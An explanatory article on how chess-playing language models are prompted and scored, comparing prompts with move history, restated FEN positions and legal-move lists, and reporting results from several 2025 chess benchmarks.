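# Giving language-model game players the legal moves and the current position in the prompt

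## What can a language-model player be shown on each turn?

A large language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that reads and produces text. Researchers also have these models play board games, especially chess. The rules of chess are exact, so a short program can check every move, and chess engines (programs that only play chess) are strong enough to grade the model's moves. Chess also has far too many positions for most of them to have appeared in a model's training data. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 10^47.

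In these tests, the model's only information about the game is in the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The prompt may contain just the moves played so far, or it may also include the current position, a list of every legal move, or both. These choices change how much the model has to work out before it can answer, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers included.

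### How a harness runs a game

The program around the model, called the harness, keeps track of the true position. On each turn, it writes a prompt, sends it to the model, searches the reply for a move and checks whether that move is legal. If it is, the harness plays it on its own board and gets the opponent's move. If the move is illegal, or the harness can't find one in the reply, it usually asks the model to try again. A model that runs out of attempts forfeits the game.

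Harnesses differ in how they provide this information. Liu and colleagues put it directly in the prompt and allow five retries before a forfeit. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the model has to request it. Each turn starts a new conversation, with no record of earlier moves, and offers three actions: fetch the current board, fetch the legal moves, or make a move. The model has at most ten exchanges to make its move, and at most three attempts in each exchange to give a valid action. It can play without fetching the board if it requests only the legal moves.

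The harness also controls how much the model may write before it moves. Liu and colleagues run four modes, with names borrowed from online chess. Bullet, Blitz and Standard all restate the position on every turn. Bullet rejects any answer that contains reasoning, Blitz permits reasoning, and Standard is for thinking models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Blindfold supplies only the moves, as a running conversation, so the model has to reconstruct the board. The testers can add the list of legal moves in any mode.

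### Writing down moves and positions

The first of two relevant notations for moves is Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which most modern chess books use. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess wrote so that chess programs could exchange games, defines its exact form. Each move gives a letter for the piece (N for knight, B for bishop, no letter for a pawn) and then the square where it lands, so Nf3 means "knight to f3". The letters a to h label the columns from White's left, and the digits 1 to 8 label the rows from White's side. A complete game is written as a string of these moves, called the move record.

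UCI notation comes from the protocol that connects chess engines to the programs that draw the board. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* specifies a move as the start square followed by the end square, plus a letter for the new piece if a pawn promotes. Nf3 on White's first move becomes g1f3, and e7e8q is a pawn reaching the last row and becoming a queen. Castling, in which the king and rook move together, is written as the king's move alone, such as e1g1.

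SAN names the piece but normally not the square it came from, so a reader of Nf3 has to know which knight can get there. UCI gives both squares without naming the piece, and a reader of g1f3 has to remember what was on g1. SAN also marks captures, checks and checkmates, so a list of moves in SAN gives a little more information than the same list in UCI.

Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, describes a position and not a move. It fits on one line. The position that serves as the example from here on arises after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 d6 4.d4, with Black to move, and its FEN is

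```
r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 0 4
```

The long first field lists the board row by row from the top, with slashes between the rows. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and a digit counts empty squares. For example, "r1bqkbnr" is a black rook on a8, an empty b8, then a bishop, queen, king, bishop, knight and rook. The next field gives the side to move, "b" for Black. "KQkq" means that both players may still castle on either side later in the game. The dash fills the field that would otherwise name a square where a pawn could capture en passant, a special capture available only right after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares. The last two numbers are the count of half-moves (single moves by one player) since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current full move.

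Two correct harnesses can print slightly different lines for the same board because they may fill the en passant field differently. The rec.games.chess standard puts "d3" there because White's pawn has just jumped over d3, even if Black has no pawn that can capture en passant. Many programs now fill the field only when such a capture is possible, and here it is not.

### Four prompts for one position

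A tester has two choices to make: the moves alone or a restated board, and a list or no list. Crossing them gives four prompts. For the example position, with the wording cut to the bone, a history-only prompt without a list looks like this:

```
Moves so far: e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 d7d6 d2d4
You are Black. What is your move?
```

The history-only prompt with a list:

```
Moves so far: e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 d7d6 d2d4
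Legal moves: a7a6 a7a5 b7b6 d6d5 e5d4 f7f6 f7f5 g7g6 g7g5 h7h6
h7h5 g8e7 g8f6 g8h6 c8d7 c8e6 c8f5 c8g4 c8h3 f8e7 d8d7 d8e7 d8f6
d8g5 d8h4 e8d7 e8e7 a8b8
You are Black. What is your move?
```

The restated board without a list:

```
Position: r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 0 4
You are Black. What is your move?
```

And the restated board with a list:

```
Position: r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 0 4
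Legal moves: a7a6 a7a5 b7b6 d6d5 e5d4 f7f6 f7f5 g7g6 g7g5 h7h6
h7h5 g8e7 g8f6 g8h6 c8d7 c8e6 c8f5 c8g4 c8h3 f8e7 d8d7 d8e7 d8f6
d8g5 d8h4 e8d7 e8e7 a8b8
You are Black. What is your move?
```

The list has 28 entries: eleven pawn moves, three by the knight on g8, six by the bishops, five by the queen, two by the king and one by a rook. It has none for the knight on c6, because that knight is pinned. White's bishop on b5 is on the same diagonal as Black's king on e8, and since Black's third move emptied d7, the knight is the only piece between them. Moving it would expose the king to capture, which the rules forbid. Without the pin, the knight could move to five squares, including d4, where White has just put a pawn. Taking that pawn with the knight (Nxd4, or c6d4 in UCI) is one of the most natural moves to consider, but only the pawn on e5 can legally capture it.

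### Three parts of the player's work

Call the current position s and the set of legal moves in it L(s). The player's job on a turn then has three parts.

State tracking takes the player from the moves to the position. It starts from the opening setup and applies each move in turn, seven of them in the example, until it has s. Move generation takes it from s to L(s), by working out where each piece can go and throwing out whatever leaves the king open to capture. Move selection is the choice of the best move in L(s). In a line:

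moves → s → L(s) → chosen move

The order is logical rather than chronological. A player need not write out all the legal moves, L(s), before considering one. It can think of Nxd4 first and then check whether Nxd4 is in L(s), roughly as people do. But it must make that check at some point, and it needs the position to do so.

The pinned knight shows how different failures can produce the same illegal move. A player with only the history might lose track of 3...d6 and believe that a pawn still stands on d7. Nxd4 would be legal in that position because the pawn would block the pin, so the player has generated moves correctly for the wrong board. A FEN in the prompt gives the player the information to avoid this mistake, since "ppp2ppp" shows that d7 and e7 are empty. The player may still fail to follow the diagonal from b5 to e8, which is a failure of move generation. With the list of legal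 moves in the prompt, the player only has to notice that c6d4 is missing.

| Prompt | Needed for a legal answer | Needed as well for a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| History-only, no list | State tracking and move generation | Move selection |
| History-only, with list | Copying any entry | State tracking and move selection |
| Restated board, no list | Move generation | Move selection |
| Restated board, with list | Copying any entry | Move selection |

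With a history-only prompt and a list of legal moves, the player can pick a legal move without any idea of where the pieces stand, but it needs that knowledge to choose sensibly. The example list includes d8g5 and d8h4, which both lose the queen for nothing, the first to a knight or bishop and the second to a knight. The list doesn't distinguish them from c8d7, which blocks the diagonal and frees the knight.

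A player given both the legal moves and the current position still has to track state and generate moves when it looks ahead. To judge e5d4, for example, it has to work out the board after the capture and what White could do next. The harness supplies L(s) only for the current position, so the list helps less the further ahead the player looks.

### What the additions save, and what they add

A chess game starts from a known setup, and each move changes the board in exactly one way, so the move record determines the current position. The position and the rules then determine the legal moves. Anyone who has the move record and knows the rules can work out the same FEN and 28 legal moves as the harness. Including them in the prompt saves the player computation but gives it no new facts about the game.

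In the protocol that Meyer-Kahlen describes, the program controlling a chess engine can send it either a position in FEN notation or the starting position, in either case followed by moves to play from there. The engine then sets up its own board and finds the legal moves itself. The two forms are equivalent for an engine because it makes no mistakes when working out the current position from the moves. A language model may well make such mistakes, so the choice of prompt is worth testing.

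The claim assumes that the player knows the rules. The prompts used by Liu and colleagues briefly describe how each piece moves but don't mention check, castling or en passant, so a model has to rely on what it learned about pins in training. If that knowledge is faulty, the absence of c6d4 from the list gives the model new information, though more about the rules of chess than about this game.

A board restated as a FEN includes the castling and en passant fields needed to determine L(s), but a plain drawing of the pieces does not. If a king and rook stand on their home squares, the drawing cannot show whether one of them has moved and come back, which would rule out castling. A player who sees only the drawing and the list of legal moves therefore learns from the list whether castling is legal.

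The exception that matters most in practice is that a restated board, such as a FEN, leaves out earlier positions. Under the rules in both harnesses, a game is drawn once the same position has occurred five times. This rule does not alter L(s), since a repeating move is still legal, but it can turn a winning move into a draw. A player given only a FEN cannot tell when a move would cause this. Liu and colleagues found that games frequently ended in fivefold repetition until they added the latest ten moves to the prompt. In the example position, the missing history does not matter, because White has just moved a pawn and pawns cannot move backwards, so no earlier position can recur.

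Tracking the position from SAN can also require working out which moves are legal. Suppose Black answers 4.d4 by moving the knight from g8 to e7. Both black knights are a knight's jump from e7, but the one on c6 is pinned. Under the rec.games.chess rules, SAN adds a letter to show which knight moved only when both moves are legal, so the correct record is Ne7. A reader who misses the pin cannot tell which knight moved. UCI notation avoids this ambiguity by recording the move as g8e7.

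### How testers score a player

The legal rate is the share of the model's answers that are legal moves. Illegal moves and replies in which the harness finds no move both lower the rate. Liu and colleagues measure it on 1,000 positions from games in their own arena.

Forfeits are counted per game, and the step from one measure to the other depends heavily on the harness. Suppose each answer is legal with probability p, the harness allows k attempts per move, and the model has to make n moves. If the attempts were independent, the chance of a forfeit somewhere in the game would be

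1 − (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

If each attempt has probability p = 0.7 of being legal, a model allowed one attempt per move would finish fewer than one in a million games of 40 moves. With three attempts per move it would forfeit about two games in three, and with six (a first answer and five retries) only about 3% of them. These figures are only illustrative because real attempts are not independent, and a model that has overlooked a pin may well overlook it again. They still show that a forfeit count is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed per move.

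The top-move rate is the share of answers that are among the three best moves according to an engine. Liu and colleagues use Stockfish, which estimates the chance of winning after each legal move. Illegal answers lower this rate, so a model can raise it either by choosing better moves or by giving fewer illegal ones. Dividing the top-move rate by the legal rate gives the share of legal answers that are top moves, which is closer to a measure of move selection alone. The comparison is still imperfect because the positions where a model finds a legal move without help may be easier. A player that picks at random from the list of legal moves has a legal rate of 100%, and in the example position it would choose one of the three top moves about 11% of the time (3 in 28).

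Liu and colleagues add a finer measure, the move advantage rate. For each position, they take the engine's estimate of the winning chance after the model's move, subtract the average over all legal moves, and divide by that average. Random legal play should therefore average zero. An illegal answer counts as a winning chance of zero and scores −100% for that position, so this measure also combines illegal moves and bad judgment in one number.

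The simplest score for whole games is the percentage of points won, counting a draw as half a win. Kolasani and colleagues' Win/Loss figure is effectively this percentage, so 50% means as many wins as losses. The score depends heavily on the opponent, and their basic opponent picks its moves at random.

A rating tries to take the opponent into account. In the Elo system, the usual one in competitive chess, a player with rating R who meets an opponent with rating Q has an expected score of

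1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76. Kolasani and colleagues play their stronger models against an engine whose skill levels have known approximate ratings, then look for the rating R at which a model's expected scores add up to its actual total. Liu and colleagues use Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, called its deviation. Every player starts at 1500 with a deviation of 350, which shrinks as they play more games.

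One of the two scales is anchored to an engine's estimated strength on a popular chess site and the other to a pool of mostly language models, so a rating of 1500 doesn't represent the same strength on both. A forfeit counts as an ordinary loss on either scale, so a model that understands chess fairly well but occasionally gives an illegal move can end up with the same rating as one that plays legally but badly.

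## Does listing the legal moves stop illegal moves?

Listing the legal moves stops most illegal moves. Liu and colleagues gave ten off-the-shelf models the same chess positions twice, once with a list of the legal moves and once without. For eight of the ten, the list removed at least 80% of the answers that were not legal moves. Only DeepSeek-R1 gave a legal answer every time.

### The same thousand positions, twice

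The positions come from earlier games in Liu and colleagues' arena, where most players were language models. After removing duplicates and positions that overlapped with the training data for their own chess model, the researchers had 57,511 left. They chose 1,000: 241 from early in a game, 472 from the middle and 287 from late in a game. To measure difficulty, they had their model try each candidate position eight times. In almost 60% of the chosen positions, it never found any of the three best moves. The test is therefore probably harder than a random sample of positions. This affects comparisons with other tests but not the comparison of the two prompts, because every position appears with both.

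Both prompts give the position in FEN and ask for the best move in UCI notation, written between a pair of answer tags. One prompt also has a line listing the legal moves in UCI; the two are otherwise identical. Non-thinking models could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and thinking models up to 16,384.

| Model | Developer | Thinking model | Legal rate with list | Legal rate without list |
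|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | yes | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | ByteDance | yes | 99.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | yes | 99.4% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | yes | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | no | 97.5% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | no | 99.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | no | 89.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | no | 93.4% | 63.7% |
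| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | no | 96.2% | 9.8% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | ByteDance | no | 59.3% | 4.5% |

Listing the legal moves cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures from 316 in 1,000 positions to 4. The list made little difference for o3 because it rarely failed without it, but the drop from 20 failures to 4 is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Without the list, Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters, gave a legal move in fewer than one position in ten. With the list, its legal-move rate came within 1.3 points of GPT-4.1's. A legal-move rate measured with a list therefore mainly measures whether the model can copy an entry into the right place, and is a poor guide to how much the model knows about the rules.

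The gap for GPT-4.1 appeared again when Liu and colleagues retested the model with different versions of the move history alongside the board. Listing the legal moves improved its results by 22 to 30 points each time.

Letting the non-thinking models reason first did not reliably help them find legal moves. Without the list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a legal rate of 75.2% in Bullet mode, which forbids reasoning, and 68.4% when it could reason first. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B also did slightly better in Bullet, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse (56.3% against 63.7%). The thinking models all did much better than these four, but they are different models with four times the token allowance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

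### In full games

Liu and colleagues also recorded what went wrong during whole games. They counted every attempt, including retries, and separated unreadable answers from readable moves that broke the rules. Four of the off-the-shelf models played both with and without a list while the harness restated the board on every turn:

| Model | List | Unreadable attempts | Illegal attempts | Games forfeited |
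|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5 of 174 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 1.4% | 40.8% | 14 of 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 5.0% | 1.6% | 12 of 182 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 9.8% | 18.4% | 34 of 106 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0 of 60 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | no | 16.9% | 8.7% | 9 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 38.5% | 9.2% | 11 of 28 |

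This comparison is less controlled than the one on fixed positions, since the games had different opponents and reached different positions. But the effect is large for all four models. With a list, illegal moves made up less than 2% of attempts. Without one, all 48 of DeepSeek-V3's games ended in a forfeit, 14 by DeepSeek-V3 and 34 by its opponents.

Unreadable answers also became less common with the list, most clearly for Doubao. Without a list, a thinking model may use up its tokens working out which moves are legal, so the harness cuts it off before it answers. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why almost a third of Gemini's attempts were unreadable even with a list.

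The most extreme case is o3, which was not given a list of legal moves in the games where the prompt restated the board. In those games, 51.1% of its attempts were unreadable and only 1.6% were illegal moves. On the 1,000 single positions, it gave a legal answer 98.0% of the time, which is odd because the prompts follow the same template. Anyone who saw only its 47.3% overall legal rate in games would badly underestimate its grasp of the rules.

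### Finding the moves of one piece

A model given the current position but no list of legal moves has to work out the moves itself. Liu and colleagues tested this separately by giving each model a position in FEN and the name of one square, then asking which piece stood there and what all its legal moves were. In 56 of the 200 questions, the square was empty or held a piece of the side not on move, so the right answer was that there were no legal moves.

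They scored the lists of moves on precision, the share of listed moves that were legal, and recall, the share of legal moves that the model listed. In the example position from the previous section, the bishop on c8 has five legal moves, along the diagonal from d7 to h3. A model that listed the first four and added b7, where Black has a pawn of its own, would score 80% on both measures. The knight on c6 is harder because it is pinned and has no legal moves, so the correct list is empty.

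| Model | Piece named correctly | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.0% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
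| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0% | 14.1% | 18.8% |

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 almost always named the piece correctly, so they could read the FEN, but they made mistakes about where the piece could go. Qwen3-8B named the right piece only 36% of the time, which suggests it often could not read the position, so restating the board in its prompt is of limited use.

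Liu and colleagues attribute the illegal moves in games to these errors adding up. On a real turn the model has to consider all its pieces, so a small error rate on each becomes a large one over the whole board. Black has sixteen pieces in the example position. If a player got each piece's moves exactly right 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the complete set right about 72% of the time. At 90% per piece, it would do so only 19% of the time. Liu and colleagues observe that only models above 90% on both precision and recall play effectively without a list. The four thinking models are above 90% on both, and GPT-4.1 just misses on precision.

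This explanation is incomplete, because a player can give a legal move without knowing all of them. If GPT-4.1 listed the legal moves itself and picked one at random, its answer would be legal about 89% of the time, which is the precision of its lists. Its actual answers were legal in 71.6% of the 1,000 positions.

A likely reason is that players pick the move that looks best, and an illegal move can look very good. In the example position, a player who overlooks the pin sees a knight that can take a pawn in the centre. If a player compares three candidate moves, each with a 10% chance of being illegal, and always picks an illegal one when there is one, it would answer legally only 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 may also check legality more thoroughly when a question is about one piece than when it has to consider the whole board.

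The single-piece scores only roughly predict how often a model will give a legal move. Qwen3-235B had a precision of about 51% on single pieces but, without a list, still gave legal moves in 64.2% of positions, perhaps because it could fall back on common moves. DeepSeek-R1 made almost no mistakes on single pieces but failed in 17.5% of positions, though some of those failures may have been unreadable answers rather than illegal moves.

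The arena's records only loosely fit the idea that errors add up. Illegal moves made up 2.1% of attempts in positions with 10 to 20 legal moves and 4.8% in positions with more than 30. These figures pool games with and without a list of legal moves. Games without a list tend to end early, while the board is still full, so they probably contribute a disproportionate share of the attempts in positions with many legal moves. Positions with fewer than ten legal moves also had a slightly higher rate (2.7%) than those with 10 to 20. In many of these, the king is probably in check, which makes most ordinary-looking moves illegal.

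### Errors that survive the list

A model can still write something else when the prompt lists the legal moves, and Seed-Coder-8B, a small model built for programming, often did. In games with a list, 14.9% of its attempts were unreadable and another 43.5% were readable moves that were not on the list. It lost 31 games, 28 of them by forfeit, and these losses lasted four moves on average.

Qwen3-235B's main problem was format. In games with a list and permission to reason, 8.4% of its attempts were unreadable and 3.6% were illegal. In Bullet mode, where it answered without reasoning, none of its attempts were unreadable, and its legal rate on the 1,000 positions rose from 89.8% to 95.9%. Skipping reasoning did not help every model with a list, since DeepSeek-V3.1's legal rate fell from 93.4% with reasoning to 80.6% in Bullet.

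Unreadable answers and illegal moves call for different remedies. A harness can do a lot to reduce unreadable answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, revised its Chess Puzzles benchmark so that the program prompts a model to continue if it stops before submitting a move. The program also tells the model how many tokens it has left and provides a tool for submitting the move. These features would not help a model that submits an illegal move in the correct format. Liu and colleagues suggest that an illegal rate above 5% deserves attention when the prompt lists the legal moves. Doubao-1.5-Pro, an older non-thinking model from ByteDance, had a rate of 5.9%, with almost no unreadable answers.

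Very small models can struggle to use a list at all. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) tried more than a dozen prompts on two small models before training them on chess. The models were a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and a 140-million-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available research model. The six best prompts all contained a FEN and a list of legal moves in SAN, and differed mainly in their framing. One addressed the model as a grandmaster, one imitated the header of a game between Magnus Carlsen and Stockfish, and one warned in capitals against playing any unlisted move. Prompts that set the grandmaster role and restricted the model to the listed moves did best. Since all six included the list, the trials don't measure what it contributes.

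Listing the legal moves guarantees little. Before training, the Llama model found the engine's best move in about 0.6% of roughly 12,800 positions. In a position with 28 legal moves, such as the example, a player choosing at random from the list would find it 3.6% of the time. The model scored well below that, so it probably wasn't choosing from the list very often.

### Why retries don't solve the problem

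Liu and colleagues' harness allows six attempts at each move, which ought to make forfeits rare. Their figures for GPT-4.1 without a list make it possible to check this, although they don't do the calculation themselves. In games, 71.8% of the model's attempts were legal, so 28.2% failed. If each attempt were independent, the chance of six failures in a row would be 0.282^6, or about 0.05%. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance of a forfeit would be

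1 − (1 − 0.282^6)^40 ≈ 2%

GPT-4.1 forfeited 34 of 106 games, or 32%. Its games averaged only about 17 moves because so many ended early, and for that length the formula gives a forfeit rate of less than 1%, or about one game in 106.

So the attempts were not independent. A model that gave an illegal move was likely to give another in the same position. For independent attempts to produce 32% forfeits in games of 17 moves, each attempt would have to fail more than half the time. A much simpler explanation is that the model got stuck in about one position in 45, failed all six attempts there, and recovered everywhere else. With the pinned knight, for example, a player told that Nxd4 is illegal, but not why, may try another move with the same knight, and all of its moves are illegal. Liu and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.2, which makes their choice of words less random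 and a repeated mistake more likely.

The same calculation for other players gives a mixed picture. Each row below uses the model's own failure rate and average game length:

| Model | List | Failed attempts | Forfeits expected if independent | Actual forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 28.2% | 0.9 | 34 of 106 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | no | 25.6% | 0.3 | 9 of 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 6.6% | under 0.001 | 12 of 182 |
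| o3 | no | 52.7% | 9.4 | 6 of 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 32.2% | 3.6 | 0 of 54 |

Nearly all of o3's and DeepSeek-R1's failures were unreadable answers, and these models forfeited no more often than they would if failures were independent. They seem to have recovered from formatting failures fairly easily, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' remark that thinking models often correct the format on a later attempt. Doubao without a list made many more illegal moves, and its failures clustered. GPT-4.1 with a list is harder to explain, because most of its failures were unreadable answers, yet it forfeited 12 games when the formula predicts almost none. It may have repeated the same faulty format in the same position, but the totals don't show whether it did.

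Extra retries are a weak substitute for a list of legal moves. With the list, GPT-4.1 forfeited 7% of its games, down from 32%, and Doubao and Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited none.

### Newer models

All of these comparisons use models released by 2025. If the pattern continues, listing the legal moves should matter less for stronger thinking models, since o3 gave legal moves in 98% of positions without the list. The exact figures may not carry over to other harnesses, since Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) also describes existing chess tests of language models as ad hoc and narrow.

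In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda had two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, play two games with the FEN and the full move history in every prompt, and gave them room to reason, up to 128,000 tokens per move. GPT-5.5 won one game in 39 moves, and Opus 4.8 won the other when its opponent ran out of tokens. The longest answers took around 25,000 tokens, more than Liu and colleagues allowed any model. Two games are very little evidence of how often such models make illegal moves, but a harness with a tighter token limit could have recorded those long answers as unreadable.

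According to a summary in the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a list of the legal moves raised Claude Opus from 8% legal moves to 73% on a benchmark called ChessBench. The blogger says a Claude model wrote the summary, in an exchange where it also gave a wrong reference and cited a mismatched paper. Neither the post nor the longer version, *ChessBench* (2026), specifies which Opus model took the test, how many positions it saw or what else was in the prompt. The figure shouldn't count as evidence without the benchmark's own report of the experiment.

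A rate of 73% with a list would also be surprising, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the same developer, reached 99.6% with a list in Liu and colleagues' test. The lower rate would suggest trouble with copying or formatting. A list of legal moves spares the model both state tracking and move generation, so a higher legal rate can't show which of the two was failing. The jump therefore doesn't confirm that the model loses track of the board, as the summary claims.

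## Without a list, does restating the position help?

Restating the position helps thinking models move legally, but it did not help the non-thinking models that Liu and colleagues tested. A model that is given the current board doesn't have to work it out from the move history, so comparing this prompt with a history-only one, with no list of legal moves in either, gives a rough idea of how much tracking the position hurts play. Liu and colleagues made this comparison on the same 1,000 positions they used to test the list. The last two columns below give each model's top-move rate divided by its legal rate.

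| Model | Thinking model | Legal rate, board restated | Legal rate, history only | Top moves among legal answers, board restated | Top moves among legal answers, history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 98.0% | 86.9% | 63% | 50% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | yes | 90.7% | 43.6% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 85.5% | 68.7% | 47% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 82.5% | 44.6% | 29% | 24% |
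| GPT-4.1 | no | 71.6% | 72.7% | 41% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 68.4% | 77.3% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | no | 64.2% | 75.3% | 26% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 63.7% | 66.0% | 27% | 21% |

Doubao gave less than half as many legal answers without the board as with it. With the board, every thinking model beat every non-thinking one by more than ten points, but with only the history, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B moved legally more often than three of the four thinking models. The small gains for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 could easily be chance, but those for Claude and Qwen3-235B are too large to be.

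Among their legal answers, all eight models chose worse moves when given only the move history. GPT-4.1 gave legal answers about as often under both prompts, but the share of those answers that were top moves fell from 41% with the board to 28% without it. Choosing at random from the legal moves in these positions would give a top move 14.8% of the time. The board evidently helped GPT-4.1 choose among legal moves. Claude's drop is small enough to be due to chance.

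The two prompts differ in format as well as in the board. The history-only prompt is a long chat in which each user message gives the opponent's last move and each earlier model reply is a bare move in UCI notation. Liu and colleagues took these moves from real games in their arena, so the model sees dozens of short answers attributed to it that another player may have chosen. That could make it more likely to reply with another bare move after little reasoning. A history written as a normal game record, with the pieces named, might give different results.

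### Thinking models lose track in long games

Liu and colleagues read the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that both models were trying to rebuild the board from the moves. If this is where they go wrong, they should fail more often in longer games. The researchers compared the average length of the conversation when a model gave a legal move with the length when it failed:

| Model | Thinking model | Turns before a legal answer | Turns before a failed answer |
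|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 88 | 129 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 88 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 72 | 112 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | yes | 70 | 112 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 94 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 92 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 94 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | no | 96 | 86 |

Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues report an average of 47 turns per conversation, but the figures in this table average about 94 when weighted by how often the model succeeded or failed. The table probably counts both players' moves, which would make 47 per side.

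For all four thinking models, the games they failed in were longer than the games they succeeded in. The non-thinking models show no such pattern. Late positions aren't harder in themselves. Across the whole arena, illegal moves fell from 5.4% of attempts in the first 40 moves to 1.4% between moves 120 and 160, partly because games with a list of legal moves last longer. Longer games seem to hurt the thinking models by giving them more moves to replay.

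Liu and colleagues picked 100 of the positions and asked DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao to write out the board from the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 got 5 right and Doubao got 1. Many answers had the wrong move number in the last field of the FEN. If a correct answer had to match the entire FEN, that error alone would make an answer wrong even with every piece in place, so the scores may slightly understate how well the models tracked the pieces. Doubao still gave a legal move from the history in 43.6% of positions, so a partly correct board is often enough to find one.

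Small errors are enough to produce results this bad. Suppose a player updates its board correctly with probability q after each half-move and never repairs a mistake. After n half-moves the chance that the whole board is right is

q^n

With q = 0.97, the chance that the model still has the correct position is 81% after the seven half-moves of the example position and about 6% after 94. The assumption is crude, since some errors disappear when the misplaced piece leaves the board, but DeepSeek-R1 could get its score even if it tracks most individual moves correctly.

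Some failures look more like a breakdown than a simple mistake. In one sample, Doubao began by tracing White's knight from g1 to f3, g5, f7 and h8. It then kept repeating that the knight went back to f7 and returned to h8.

Replaying a long game also takes more tokens, so some of the failures may be answers that the harness cut off at the token limit. The records of full games suggest that wrong moves are a bigger problem than cut-off answers, at least for Doubao. With only the history and no list, 39.2% of its attempts were illegal and 2.8% were unreadable, whereas with the board restated, 8.7% were illegal and 16.9% were unreadable. However, these games may well have been shorter than the conversations in the test, in which case the token limit would matter less in them.

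### Why the other models do no worse

A player can often give a legal move without knowing where most of the pieces are. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly worked from the last move in the conversation, which they call a sign of laziness. In the same game in which Doubao got stuck, GPT-4.1's side had last played f1h3, and the model gave h3e6 as its next move without explanation. The piece had just moved diagonally to h3, so it can move diagonally, and h3e6 is another diagonal move. If g4 and f5 are empty, h3e6 has a fair chance of being legal.

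In the example position, this shortcut can produce either a legal or an illegal move. Black's last move was d7d6, and pushing the same pawn again, d6d5, is legal. Black's move before that was b8c6, but moving the same knight again, c6d4, is illegal because the knight is pinned. The shortcut is as easy after 100 moves as after ten, which would explain why the non-thinking models' failures don't depend on the length of the game. It also ignores what the move achieves, which fits GPT-4.1's lower share of top moves.

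Claude 3.7 Sonnet reconstructed part of the board. Its answer listed the pieces it could place from recent moves, including a bishop on h3, a rook or queen on e7 and the black king on a6, then chose e7a7 as a possible checkmate. Liu and colleagues count this as a real attempt at reconstruction that uses few tokens. But the answer did not address whether the king could take the piece on a7, the square next to it. A partial reconstruction like this can produce a legal move and still be a poor basis for choosing a good one.

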